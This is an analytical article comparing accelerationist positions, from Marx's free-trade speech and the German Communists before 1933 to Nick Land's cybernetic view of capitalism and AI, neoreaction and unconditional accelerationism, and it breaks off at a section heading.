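# Accelerationist positions compared: effective accelerationism, ameliorism and the wish for societal collapse

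## What accelerationism means and how its versions can be compared

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up some process already under way in society (capitalism, technology or conflict) instead of resisting it. The word comes from a 1967 science fiction novel and entered academic philosophy around 2010 as a term of criticism. It now refers to two movements with very little in common: technologists who want artificial intelligence to advance as fast as markets allow, and neo-Nazis who hope to bring society down by violence.

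Most people who meet one of the two uses have no reason to suspect the other. In February 2024 the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, used the word in his yearly public speech, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024*. Burgess (2024) defined accelerationists as "extremists who want to trigger a so-called 'race war'" and said they had been endorsing attacks on power networks, electrical substations and railways. He thought it "largely big talk" but worried that one person acting alone might go through with it. ASIO gave the same definition in writing to a parliamentary inquiry. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs References Committee's *Introduction and context*, the agency counts these accelerationists among "nationalist and racist violent extremists", a category that the federal police describe as including neo-Nazism, white supremacism and fascism. In April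 2024 Burgess (2024) told the National Press Club about an encrypted "neo-Nazi chat room" whose members were discussing how to provoke a race war. In the same address he commented drily on "tech-evangelists" who oversell AI, a few of whom might well have called themselves accelerationists too.

By then effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was about two years old, and its supporters were putting the abbreviation next to their names on social media. Noys, the British critical theorist who coined "accelerationism" as a philosophical term, has watched its use by e/acc and the far right with some dismay. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) describes e/acc as a reappearance of the idea "in the upper levels of the corporate world", with the aim of spreading human consciousness, or whatever replaces it, through the universe. On the far right, Noys writes, the word means accelerating conflict,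 and the people who use it often treat it as a label or a meme.

### From a novel to a term of criticism

In Roger Zelazny's *Lord of Light* (1967), a small elite with advanced machines rules a colonised planet in the guise of Hindu gods and keeps everyone else at a pre-industrial level. Zelazny gave the name Accelerationists to the faction that wants to share the technology with the population. They disagree with the other gods about who should have the machines and how soon, and their programme does not require life to get worse first.

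That element arrived with Benjamin Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Noys used "accelerationism" to name a turn in 1970s French thought that he found in three books: *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976). He defined it as an exotic variety of *politique du pire* ("the politics of the worst"), which means making or letting things get worse in the hope that a better order will follow. On his account, the reasoning was that capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, so radicals should push it further along its own path, and the worse it gets the better. Noys meant the term as a criticism, but others adopted it for their own positions.

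*Nowhere Fast*, a history of the word "accelerationism" by Xenogothic, a blogger who took part in the later debates, begins with a circle of online writers in the late 2000s. They were bothered that capitalism seemed to be speeding up while wages and culture stood still, and that the financial crash of 2008 had discredited the system without producing anything to replace it. This account fits well enough with Noys's claim to have coined the word, since Noys also recalls that accelerationism first thrived in blog debates.

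Noys has since changed his definition. In 2025 he described accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". This definition refers to technology where the earlier one referred to worsening. It fits the left-wing writers of the 2010s well, but it does not fit e/acc, whose supporters are content with capitalism, and it fits neo-Nazis even less. Noys nevertheless attributes both e/acc and neo-Nazi accelerationism to "the strength and persistence of right accelerationism", which he traces to a taste for myth and will that goes back to Friedrich Nietzsche. This may have some merit as intellectual history, but it does not help much in working out what a given accelerationist wants to happen next.

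### The passage in *Anti-Oedipus*

Nearly every account of accelerationism goes back to one paragraph of *Anti-Oedipus*, which relies on the term deterritorialisation. Deleuze and Guattari use this word for the way capitalism loosens customs, roles and ties from their settled places. For example, a village weaver's trade, house, customers and marriage prospects might all depend on one place and its habits. A railway then brings in cheaper factory cloth, and within a few years the weaver has lost those ties, without any decree, and is selling labour by the hour in a town where nobody knows the family. A companion term, decoding, refers to the loss of fixed meanings. The philosopher Vincent Le illustrates it with food and sex, which custom once assigned to sustenance and marriage but the market turns into goods that stir up further desires.

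Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism did this more thoroughly than any earlier form of society, but also always did the reverse, which they called reterritorialisation. The weaver's children, for example, acquire new ties such as a wage contract, a rent book and a passport. In their view, capitalism never completes the loosening because it has to turn whatever it sets free into something it can sell. The critic Mark Fisher saw the result in a society where food banks exist alongside iPhones.

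In the paragraph, Deleuze and Guattari asked where the revolutionary path lies. One answer came from the economist Samir Amin, who advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. They compared his advice to fascist economic policy and wondered whether the path might run the opposite way: "To go still further, that is, in the movement of the market". Perhaps, they wrote, things were not yet deterritorialised enough. They borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche, who had written that nobody should hold back the levelling of European man and that one should even accelerate it. They ended with "we haven't seen anything yet".

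This founding passage makes few firm claims. Most of it consists of questions, and the central claim begins with "perhaps". Deleuze and Guattari do not explain who is to do the accelerating or how, and "the movement of the market" could mean freer trade, faster machines or the break-up of families and nations. Readers have had to fill in these details themselves, which largely explains how people with opposite politics could all claim the passage.

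It is also doubtful that the passage recommends making things worse. Elsewhere in the same book, in lines that Xenogothic quotes, Deleuze and Guattari write that "the death of a social machine has never been heralded by a disharmony" and that such machines feed on the crises they provoke. If that is right, *politique du pire* is a poor strategy, because a deeper crisis would only help sustain capitalism. People close to the movement still disagree about whether accelerationism means making things worse, including Maya B. Kronic and Armen Avanessian, who edited its main anthology together in 2014. Avanessian holds that all accelerationist thought rests on answering the contradictions of capitalism by aggravating them. Kronic calls this a misconception and says that no accelerationist author has ever advocated it. Noys's 2010 definition is therefore more useful as an accusation to be checked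 against each author than as a description of accelerationism as a whole.

Historians of the movement usually count three waves. The first arose in France in the years after the student revolt of May 1968. The second formed in the 1990s at the University of Warwick around Nick Land, a philosopher who sided with capitalism against human control of it. The third was the left-wing revival of the 2010s, when Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed taking over capitalist technology for a post-capitalist society. The two most common uses of "accelerationism" today fall outside these waves. Neo-Nazis picked up the word in the late 2010s, probably through online circles that were reading Land, for a strategy that some of them had preached since the 1970s. E/acc followed in 2022 and also took some of its ideas from Land.

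### Three questions for every version

The name "accelerationism" is a bad basis for comparison because it covers several separate beliefs. In a 2017 *Guardian* article quoted by Xenogothic, the journalist Andy Beckett wrote that accelerationists want technology and capitalism "massively sped up and intensified", either because this is best for humanity or because there is no alternative. He wrote that they also think it a delusion that anyone can control economic and technological progress, and that they often believe upheaval "has a value in itself". A person can want either faster technology or upheaval without wanting the other, so it is better to compare the versions one belief at a time.

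The first question is whether gradual improvement is worth having. Ameliorists, who think people can make the world better by deliberate steps that they check and correct, say it is, and regard it as the normal way to get anything done. Opponents can object that small steps are too slow, so people go without benefits they could have had, or that small steps do harm by making a bad system bearable and so helping it last. An ameliorist can meet the first objection by taking the steps faster, but this will not satisfy someone who makes the second, because they consider a successful reform worse than a failed one.

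The second question is whether anyone should deliberately speed up change. A yes tells us almost nothing unless we know which change is meant, since effective accelerationists want to accelerate technology and the extremists in Burgess's speech want to accelerate racial conflict. The question also assumes that people can affect the pace. If Beckett's accelerationists are right that nobody can control the process, it is hard to see what they add by urging it on. Unconditional accelerationists accept this, and attach no political programme to the acceleration of capitalism and technology because they regard it as beyond human control. Other accelerationists have to believe that people have at least enough influence to speed up change, and they then need to explain why people could not use the same influence to direct it or slow it down.

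A plain yes or no is most misleading on the third question, whether hard times or national collapse would be welcome. At least four attitudes are possible. Someone may see collapse as a danger and give up other good things to make it less likely, or see it as regrettable but worth risking for the sake of their goals. They may also see it as a means, believing that the better order they want can come only once the present one has gone, or as good in itself, whatever follows.

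Accepting disaster as a side effect of a plan is easily confused with relying on it as a means. Suppose the plan goes ahead and the expected disaster never comes. People who accepted disaster as a side effect will be delighted to get what they wanted without it, while those who relied on it will find that their plan has failed. Moral philosophers draw much the same distinction between foreseen and intended harm. The first group has every reason to adopt a safeguard with only minor drawbacks, even if they argue about what counts as minor, whereas the second group has a reason to sabotage it.

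The attitudes also call for different evidence. Someone who accepts damage for the sake of other gains has to show that the gains outweigh the damage, given how likely it is. Someone who treats collapse as a means has to show that societies which break down tend to give way to the order that person wants, and historical evidence bears on that claim. Evidence about consequences cannot refute the view that collapse is good in itself, but few people seem to hold that view in a pure form. Lyotard came near it when he wrote that English workers of the industrial revolution "enjoyed the mad destruction of their organic body" in the mines and foundries, though this is a claim about what people desire rather than about what is good. Many who praise hardship turn out to value what they think it produces, such as toughness or unity, so they too treat it as a means.

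The answer also depends on how bad a time one has in mind. The same person may accept bankruptcies as a side effect but see human extinction as a danger to avoid by almost any means. Welcoming a crash is also different from working to cause one, and plenty of people have done only the former.

A recession is a convenient case for comparing the positions because it is harmful and familiar. Suppose output falls for a year, unemployment doubles and many firms close. An ameliorist wants the government to shorten the recession. The central bank would cut interest rates, and the state would pay the unemployed and perhaps bring forward some building work. Officials would monitor the figures and change course if the measures failed. Afterwards, someone would investigate what went wrong with the banks.

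A supporter of e/acc would dislike the recession too, mainly because it deprives new companies of investment. But they would probably oppose rescuing old companies, arguing that their failure frees workers and money for something better. If automation caused the recession, slowing it down would be the remedy they liked least. They would accept the job losses as a harm that comes with growth, and would want growth to return as soon as possible.

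People who want collapse see it as a problem that recessions usually end. They consider unemployment pay harmful because it keeps people fed and leaves them with some trust in the government. A militant would try to turn the jobless against their neighbours while the anger lasted. The militant and an e/acc supporter might both oppose a government bail-out, and could look like allies at that point. But if employment were back to normal two years later, the e/acc supporter would be pleased, while the militant would have lost an opportunity.

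## "The worse, the better": Marx on free trade and the German Communists before 1933

Long before anyone spoke of accelerationism, socialists argued about whether hard times would bring them closer to power. Nick Land has claimed Karl Marx as a forerunner of the movement, partly because of a speech Marx gave to the Democratic Association of Brussels on 9 January 1848. Marx spent most of the speech explaining how free trade would hurt workers, but he ended by voting for it.

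Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, two years earlier, and free-traders were telling workers that cheap bread would make them better off. Marx had put his name down to speak at a free-trade congress in Brussels, but it closed before his turn came, so he gave his answer to the Association instead. The argument of Marx's *On the Question of Free Trade* runs roughly like this:

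1. Free trade means freedom for capital. Without tariffs, capital grows faster and reaches further.
2. Growing capital uses more machinery and divides labour more finely. Anyone can then do what skilled workers used to do, so workers compete harder for jobs. Small firms that cannot keep up go under, and their owners become workers too.
3. Manufacturers produce more and more for markets they know little about, so crises become more frequent and more severe. Each crisis leaves capital in fewer hands and adds to the number of people who live by wages.
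4. Once tariffs have gone, workers can no longer blame tariffs for their poverty. Marx compares such excuses to curtains that hide the workers' "true enemy", which is capital.
5. Free trade also breaks up old nationalities, so the conflict between workers and owners stands out more clearly and reaches its extreme point. This hastens the revolution.
6. People who want the revolution should therefore vote for free trade.

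Marx did not explain why the revolution would be a good thing, presumably because his audience agreed with him. He did give figures for the earlier steps in his argument, reporting that the number of cotton spinners in 36 Manchester factories fell from 1,088 in 1829 to 448 in 1841, while the number of spindles they tended rose by 53,353. He expected cheap bread to lower wages, since employers could pay less and still keep their workers alive, and he quoted David Ricardo, an economist the free-traders revered, to the same effect.

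But Marx also conceded that workers do best when capital is growing, because they are the first to suffer when it stagnates. He thought they would eventually be ruined even if capital kept growing. He did not expect tariffs to save them either. Tariffs, he argued, help a country build large-scale industry, which then depends on the world market, so protection eventually leads to free trade.

The forecast has not held up well. Real wages in Britain rose under free trade in the second half of the nineteenth century, and the predicted revolution never came. Marxists took power in 1917 in Russia, which had some of the highest tariffs in Europe. The fourth step looks especially weak, because workers who can no longer blame tariffs may blame foreigners, Jews or the government just as easily as their employers.

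### Misery or development

People have taken two different ideas from Marx about why capitalism leads to revolution. On the misery reading, workers revolt when life becomes unbearable, so anything that makes their lives worse brings the revolution nearer. On the development reading, capitalism makes a different society possible by creating big factories, worldwide trade and a working class large and organised enough to take them over. Misery may well accompany this development, but it does not cause the revolution.

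The speech contains material for both readings. Marx says that the lowest wage on which workers can survive keeps sinking, and that the working class will live on only "after leaving many corpses upon the industrial battlefield". But in the *Communist Manifesto*, published the following month, he and Friedrich Engels express great admiration for what capitalist industry had built. Lenin took the development reading when he wrote in 1918 that socialism was inconceivable without large-scale capitalist engineering.

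The two readings imply opposite attitudes towards reforms. In 1847 British workers won a law limiting the working day in textile mills to ten hours for women and young people. Marx treats it as a success, but if misery drives revolution it was a setback, because it made factory life more bearable. He tells his audience that the workers had sided with the manufacturers against the landlords over grain, that the landlords took revenge by helping the workers get the law, and that the workers "have not miscalculated". This is hard to reconcile with a belief that workers should want things to get worse.

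Even so, Marx called free trade "destructive" and supported it because it sharpened the conflict between classes, not because it would build anything. Such conflict can sharpen even while wages rise, for example when an industry is booming and its workers have a strong union that calls more strikes.

Avanessian and Kronic disagree over whether accelerationists want to aggravate capitalism's contradictions, and part of the trouble is the word "contradiction". Marxists use it for a conflict built into the system, such as the one between factories in which thousands of people work together and profits that go to a few owners. Larger factories and a better-educated workforce both aggravate that contradiction without anyone having to suffer. So Avanessian could be right about the contradictions without accelerationism being a politics of the worst.

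Whether Kronic's denial is true depends heavily on who counts as an accelerationist author. If Marx does, the denial is false, because he supported free trade on the grounds that it would push the antagonism between classes "to the extreme point". The denial is much easier to defend if only the writers who adopted the name in the 2010s count. Noys's original charge of *politique du pire* is harder to prove than Avanessian's claim, since it requires someone to deliberately choose the worse of two available outcomes. Marx comes close, because he voted for free trade while thinking that "the whole severity of the economic laws" would fall on workers under it. But he did not believe capitalism offered a better outcome, so he was mostly choosing how soon capitalism would end.

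### The slogan and the reformist reply

"The worse, the better" sums up the misery reading. Writers usually credit the phrase to Nikolai Chernyshevsky, a Russian radical of the 1860s who influenced Lenin, but the evidence is weak. New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolai Chernyshevsky* says only that he is "reputed" to have used it, meaning that the poor would become readier for revolution as their conditions got worse. But hungry people may be too busy finding food to organise, and even if hardship does make them readier for revolution, the revolution may fail or the wrong people may lead it.

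Eduard Bernstein, a German Social Democrat, made the best-known reply from within Marxism. In a series of articles from 1896 and a book of 1899, known in English as *Evolutionary Socialism*, he argued that Marx's forecasts were not coming true. Small and medium firms were surviving, more people owned property, and credit, cartels and faster communications seemed to be making crises milder. Meanwhile, workers were gaining votes, unions, co-operatives and factory laws. Bernstein thought these gains would build on each other, because workers with votes and unions were better placed to win further reforms. He also thought a sudden collapse would be bad for socialists, since they would have to run a country before they had learned how. He notoriously wrote that the final goal of socialism meant nothing to him and the movement everything. Karl Popper later made a more general case for piecemeal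 reform.

Rosa Luxemburg answered him in *Social Reform or Revolution*. She argued that credit does not prevent crises, since it lets firms expand even further beyond what people can buy and then dries up just when firms need it. Unions can get workers the best price the market allows for their labour, but they cannot abolish the labour market, and new machinery and the ruin of small producers keep undoing their work. Laws will not abolish wage labour either, since no law created it. Workers sell their labour because they own nothing else. In her view, anyone who chose reform instead of revolution was therefore choosing a different goal, a somewhat improved capitalism.

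Luxemburg valued the fight for reforms because it taught workers to organise, but she thought reforms would never amount to socialism, however many of them workers won. She did not want reforms to fail, so her view was far from "the worse, the better". Bernstein was closer to the truth than Luxemburg on wages and small firms, but he was badly wrong about crises. The one that began in 1929 was far worse than anything either of them had seen before.

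By then the two sides had separate parties. Luxemburg helped found the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) at the end of 1918. According to Bahne's *„Sozialfaschismus“ in Deutschland*, a history of the party's attitude to its rivals, she told the founding congress that the "substitute Marxism" of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) had condemned the movement to waste away inside capitalist society. Two weeks later, soldiers deployed by an SPD-led government murdered her, and the Communists never forgave the SPD for it.

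### The German Communists as a test

Germany between 1928 and 1933 is one of the best historical tests of the slogan. Conditions became much worse, the country already had a large revolutionary party, and for a time some of the party's leaders said openly that a Nazi government would help them.

They could say so because the theory of "social fascism" held that the SPD was itself a kind of fascist party. The theory dated from the winter of 1923–24, and the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow body that directed Communist parties abroad, revived it in 1928 and 1929. *After Hitler, Our Turn* (2021), an episode of the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century, opens with Stalin's version, in which social democracy and fascism are "not poles apart, but twins". In February 1930, when the chancellor was a Social Democrat, the German Communists' chairman, Ernst Thälmann, told parliament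 that fascism already ruled in Germany.

According to Bahne, the party concluded that it had to defeat the SPD before it could defeat the Nazis, so it aimed its "main blow" at the SPD. In August 1931 it backed a referendum to bring down the SPD-led government of Prussia, the largest German state. *Der „wiederentdeckte“ Hauptgegner*, a German study of the episode, notes that a right-wing veterans' league had started the campaign and that the Nazis supported it.

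The party came closest to a pure *politique du pire* the following month. *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975), a fiercely partisan history, quotes an internal Communist paper according to which an SPD coalition facing divided workers would be "a thousand times worse" than an open fascist dictatorship facing united ones. The comparison assumes that a dictatorship would unite the workers, which was in doubt.

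People usually sum up this attitude as "After Hitler, our turn", which The History of the Twentieth Century uses as a title. The phrase's origin is obscure. The closest recorded statement is from a speech to parliament on 14 October 1931 by Hermann Remmele, one of the party's three leaders. Leon Trotsky, an exiled Bolshevik and critic of the German party, quoted the speech at length in *Stalinist Zig-zags on the Question of the “United Front”* (1932). In his version, Remmele said that once the fascists were in power, the workers would form a united front and "make a clean sweep of everything", and he credited Heinrich Brüning, the Catholic chancellor, with putting the point so plainly. Remmele added that the fascists would "shoot their bolt quicker than any other government", because they would print money and ruin the public.

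Trotsky was an enemy of the party leadership and had reason to pick out the worst lines. But the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's parliamentary index, *Registereintrag der stenographischen Reichstagsberichte*, lists a speech by Remmele on Brüning's second cabinet, which took office that month. Trotsky adds that the party printed the speech in huge numbers, with a membership form attached. The slogan is thus a fair summary of what Remmele said, though probably not a quotation.

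It also summarized only one phase. In another text, republished by the WSWS (World Socialist Web Site), Trotsky wrote that the idea of letting the fascists take power had ruled the party's leadership for "several months at a stretch" and that nobody repeated it any longer. By January 1932 the party was saying that the fight could not wait until Hitler was in office. Its priorities changed much less. *Revolutionary Mass Propaganda*, Watson's study of the party's campaign in the summer of 1932, finds that the main target of the new "Antifascist Action" was still the SPD.

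Trotsky objected to Remmele that if the workers were too passive to keep Hitler out, there was no reason to expect them to become active once he controlled the police. This had not happened in Italy under Mussolini. In *For a Workers’ United Front Against Fascism*, Trotsky (1932) warned German Communists that fascism in power would "ride over your skulls and spines like a terrific tank", and urged them to make a limited agreement with the SPD. The Bolsheviks had made the same sort of agreement in August 1917, when General Kornilov marched on the Russian capital. They joined forces against him with the parties of the government that was holding Trotsky in prison, and about two months later they overthrew that government.

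The election results show which parties benefited from the slump. The unemployment figures are annual averages, and Watson puts the number of unemployed in the summer of 1932 at six million.

| National election | Communists | Social Democrats | Nazis | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 10.6% | 29.8% | 2.6% | 1.4 million |
| September 1930 | 13.1% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 3.1 million |
| July 1932 | 14.3% | 21.6% | 37.3% | 5.6 million |
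| November 1932 | 16.9% | 20.4% | 33.1% | 5.6 million |

The Communists' gains during the crisis could make their plan seem to be working, but they were smaller than the SPD's losses. The two workers' parties' combined share of the vote fell from 40.4 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in November 1932, while the Nazis gained about thirty points. After the 1930 election, in which the Nazi vote rose sevenfold, the Communist Party called the result "the beginning of the end" for the Nazis, according to a chronology on the Marxists Internet Archive. Millions of desperate people had stopped believing in the existing order, as the misery reading predicts, but most of them did not conclude that capital was the enemy.

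Hard times also weakened the party's ability to act. Watson reports that its membership more than doubled to over 280,000, but many of the new members were unemployed and could not pay their dues. By April 1932, 50 of the 130 local groups in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, had not settled their accounts for February. The more serious problem was that the party relied on strikes, and unemployed members could not strike.

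The growth of the Communists also frightened other people into supporting Hitler. The Nazis lost two million votes in November 1932 and might have declined further. Blick quotes the banker Kurt von Schröder, who later testified that this setback made heavy industry's support for the Nazis "a matter of special urgency". Historians disagree about how much businessmen mattered, and Blick gives them a larger role than most would. But the fear of communism was real, and conservatives around the president made Hitler chancellor in January 1933.

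The Nazis then destroyed the KPD within months. Police arrested Thälmann in March 1933. His captors shot him after eleven years in prison, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Ernst Thaelmann Speaks at the Dedication of the Memorial to the Participants*. Remmele escaped to the Soviet Union, where Stalin's secret police killed him, according to Fritz Bauer Forum's *Hermann Remmele*. In the summer of 1933, what remained of the party was still planning what to do when the Nazi regime collapsed. Bahne thinks this confidence came partly from memories of the winter of 1923–24, when the state had banned the KPD and its members had outwitted the police. The Comintern dropped the theory of social fascism only at the end of 1934.

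The German case refutes the claim that worsening conditions reliably favour the left, but one country over five years is too little evidence to show how often hard times help revolutionaries. They did help in Russia, where defeat and hunger brought down the government in 1917 and the Bolsheviks took over. Evidence from many elections after financial crises is a better guide to what usually happens.

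In Bahne's view, the needs of Soviet foreign policy increasingly set the KPD's line, so its leaders may partly have been justifying orders they had to follow anyway. It is also uncertain whether an alliance with the SPD would have stopped Hitler. The two parties together won more votes than the Nazis in November 1932 but fell far short of a majority, and many Social Democrats hated the Communists as much as the Communists hated them. The reformists did not do well either. The SPD kept Brüning in office from October 1930 as the lesser evil, despite his cuts, and lost votes at every election.

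But the Communists' mistake was harder to correct. A party that backs a bad compromise can usually withdraw from it at the next vote. The Communists were relying on a second chance after Hitler took power, which his government denied them.

### Decadent Action

A much milder version of the idea appeared in Britain in the 1990s. Decadent Action was an anarchist group that posed as a gang of consumer terrorists. It argued that only a collapse of credit could end capitalism, and that people should cause one by spending far more than they could afford, preferably on pleasure. This spending would push up inflation, the credit system would fail, and revolution would become possible. The group opposed Buy Nothing Day, an annual protest against shopping. It also organised a Phone-in Sick Day, and Channel 4 gave it a half-hour programme in 1997.

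It is hard to know how seriously the members meant any of this, but the financial crisis of 2008 was a fair test of the theory. Households in the United States and Britain had borrowed heavily, and credit seized up. Governments rescued the banks, capitalism survived, and many of the people who had borrowed too much lost their homes.

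## Nick Land and the 2013 left manifesto on what speed is for

Marx voted for free trade because he thought it would bring the end of capitalism closer. Nick Land accepts much of his reasoning but drops the conclusion. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land quotes Marx's Brussels speech and comments that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing. Capitalism grows by constantly ruining firms, trades and whole industries, so in Land's view a socialist who waits for it to destroy itself has misunderstood how it works.

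Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. Lê (2026) writes in *The no-human future* that Land still hoped for an insurrection against capitalism around 1988, but by 1993 had decided that capitalism's own inventions would achieve more. Lê thinks Land's aim throughout was to cure people of the belief that the universe revolves around them, and a machine far cleverer than any human seemed likely to do that more thoroughly than a revolution.

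In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, a feminist philosopher of technology, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick. Its members and associates, including Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9, mixed computing with French theory, science fiction, rave music and the occult. The group had a reputation for heavy amphetamine use, and it soon lost its funding. Land resigned, had a breakdown and reappeared a few years later in Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist and edited travel guides.

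### Capitalism as a feedback loop

Land's best-known text from these years is "Meltdown", a 1994 talk later collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011). It opens with "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity", the supposed point at which markets and machines improve themselves faster than people can follow or control. Most of the talk is closer to science fiction than to argument, with special police hunting AIs and a Los Angeles controlled by drug money. Land makes the case more plainly in his 2017 essay, using terms from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

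A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback. It turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, so the temperature stays about the same. With positive feedback, a small change causes more change in the same direction. If a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the speaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks that up too, until the speaker howls.

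Land thinks commerce and industry form a self-reinforcing loop. A merchant who finds new customers for cloth gives a mill reason to buy better machines. The machines make cloth cheaper, which attracts more customers, and the profits pay for the next machines.

How far this feedback goes depends on how much each round of sales adds to the next. Suppose £100 of new sales leads the mill to invest, and the lower prices then bring in another £120. The next additions are £144 and about £173. After ten rounds the latest addition is £619, and the additions keep growing without limit. But if the first £100 brings in only £50 more, the next additions are £25 and £12.50, and the total never gets past £200, although this is positive feedback too. Land's argument therefore works only if each round is bigger than the last, even as markets fill up and energy and materials become scarcer, and he mostly takes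 this for granted.

A singularity also requires the rounds to get shorter, because growth at a steady rate never reaches a point where everything happens at once. "Meltdown" contains a list of ten dates that fits this pattern: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980 and so on up to 2011. The gaps halve each time, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012. Land does not explain what happened in these years, and he may have meant the list as a joke or a piece of numerology. It failed as a forecast. World output grew faster and faster from the eighteenth century until about 1970, but it has mostly grown more slowly since.

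Land also regards the loop as a kind of intelligence. Firms try many products and methods, the profitable ones survive, and other firms copy them, so markets produce solutions that nobody planned. Until now people have had to do the inventing. In "Meltdown", Land imagines AI taking over that work "as markets learn to manufacture intelligence", so that the loop stops depending on human brains and man becomes "a problem, drag". In the 2017 essay he calls mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master".

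In the mid-1990s, much AI research still relied on expert systems, which follow rules that programmers write by hand. Land thought these systems were too confining and correctly expected the breakthrough to come from connectionism, which builds networks of simple units that learn from examples. He added that no one would know what to expect from these networks. Today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind.

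Still, this does not show that the market as a whole is intelligent in any sense that involves wanting something. Natural selection also finds solutions that nobody planned, and few biologists conclude that it has a purpose. As Epoch Magazine points out, Land increasingly treats trade, empire and law as surface effects of a runaway process, which makes it hard to say what evidence about them could count against his view.

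Politics is the thermostat in this picture. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism itself ties down again whatever it sets loose. Land, as Lyddon explains in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, thinks that only politics does this, in a vain attempt to hold capital back. He can therefore expect capitalism to dissolve every custom and institution once governments stop interfering.

In "Meltdown", Land calls governments collectively the "Human Security System" and lists the powers that world trade has supposedly wrecked, from Napoleon's closed continental market to the Third Reich and the Soviet bloc. The list overstates the role of trade, since the Red Army, supplied by a planned economy, did more than commerce to defeat the Third Reich. Land also puts fascism and social democracy in the same category, as the German Communists had done, but his reason is that he thinks both were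 reactions against a market that had escaped control.

### What Land wants to happen

Land considers gradual reform a failing brake. He argues that technology changes faster and faster while institutions take as long as ever to decide, so public debate begins too late. There is some truth in this, as parliaments' attempts to regulate new technology show, but governments can sometimes act quickly. They put together bank rescues within weeks in 2008, and in 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

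It is less clear whether Land thinks anyone should speed things up. In 2017 he wrote that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it". In a 2025 interview for *The Spectator*, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he told Sobchak, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it". He also said that "the acceleration isn't progress". He thinks capital grows in order to grow and that speed serves no purpose beyond that, so if he recommends speed, it is not because it makes people richer, freer or healthier.

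Land's answer to the third question goes further than any other accelerationist's. He wrote in "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he expects states to dissolve long before then. Lê thinks the prospect fills Land with joy. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes a passage from Lê's essay in which the only thing people can contribute to this future is to "get out of the way".

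Accounts conflict on whether Land's position amounts to "the worse, the better". Alex Williams, later one of Land's main critics on the left, wrote in the art journal e-flux in June 2013 that Land took this strategy to new extremes. Yet the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, quoted in an online introduction called *u acc primer*, cites Williams for the view that nobody has ever wanted to speed capitalism towards its doom. Wolfendale adds that this includes Land, who likes capitalism and does not want it to collapse under its own contradictions.

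Wolfendale seems to be right about capitalism, but this is not very reassuring. If markets and machines kept improving for centuries while humanity lived comfortably alongside them, someone who merely accepted human extinction as a side effect would be delighted, whereas Land might suspect that something was still holding the process back. He does not seem to see extinction as a means either, at least not to anything people would enjoy. Lê describes Land as committed to an inhuman "knowing of the real", which is close to saying that the outcome is good whatever it does to us.

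Few people will share that value, and Land has trouble giving them a reason to. Williams objects that Land reduces theory to a stimulant, which excites readers without having to match any truth outside it. If so, Land cannot ask anyone to accept his conclusion on the grounds that it is true. Williams also repeats the philosopher Reza Negarestani's more technical objection that computers work in separate steps and round off their numbers, so they can never quite match the continuous processes of nature. In a system such as the weather, small rounding errors grow large. This gap seems too small to stop Land's loop, whose machines need to outperform their competitors but don't need to copy nature perfectly.

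### Neoreaction and unconditional accelerationism

In Shanghai, Land moved to the far right. e-flux's *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries* traces much of his writing in this period to the blog of Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer whose company was backed by the investor Peter Thiel. In 2012, Land's long online essay *The Dark Enlightenment* gave the neoreactionary movement a second name.

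*Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a *New Yorker* article, summarises his case against democracy. Every group of voters can gain by voting itself a benefit at everybody else's expense, and no group gains by holding back, so money keeps flowing from productive people to unproductive ones until the country is ruined. Yarvin's remedy is to turn states into businesses. In theory, the owners would govern well to protect the value of their property, and unhappy residents could move elsewhere, like customers changing shops.

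This might go wrong because an owner who also commands the police can make leaving harder or forbid it. Triple Ampersand (2025) concedes that majorities can be stupid, but objects that Land mistakes democracy for "rule by headcount" and overlooks the chance it gives people to contest decisions. Governments also learn of their mistakes when people contest decisions, so a ruler who never has to justify anything will learn of them later, if at all.

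The turn fits poorly with Land's earlier philosophy. If politics can only slow things down, it should hardly matter who is in power. Yet Sobchak quotes him describing China's mixture of communism and capitalism as "the greatest political engine of social and economic development" in history, which implies that politics can also speed things up. He also told her that he likes liberalism and worries that mass immigration will destroy it, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that nothing human will survive. The philosopher Ray Brassier, a former student of Land's, complained in 2017 that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to "standard reactionary stuff".

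Some of Land's younger readers, the unconditional accelerationists (u/acc), kept the feedback loop but left out the politics. Land welcomed these "brilliant young thinkers" in 2017, although their view that nobody can steer the process undercuts his own plans for government as much as anyone else's. They consider reform futile rather than harmful, see no point in urging people to go faster, and would treat a collapse as something to observe.

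This is more consistent than neoreaction, but it depends on a very strong claim about human powerlessness. The ozone agreement and the near-worldwide refusal to clone human beings are both counterexamples. The CCRU's own idea of hyperstition, its word for stories that make themselves real, raises another difficulty. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that superintelligence is coming can attract the money to build it. If stories can change the course of events, then people have some influence over the process, and different stories might change its direction.

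### The left's answer in 2013

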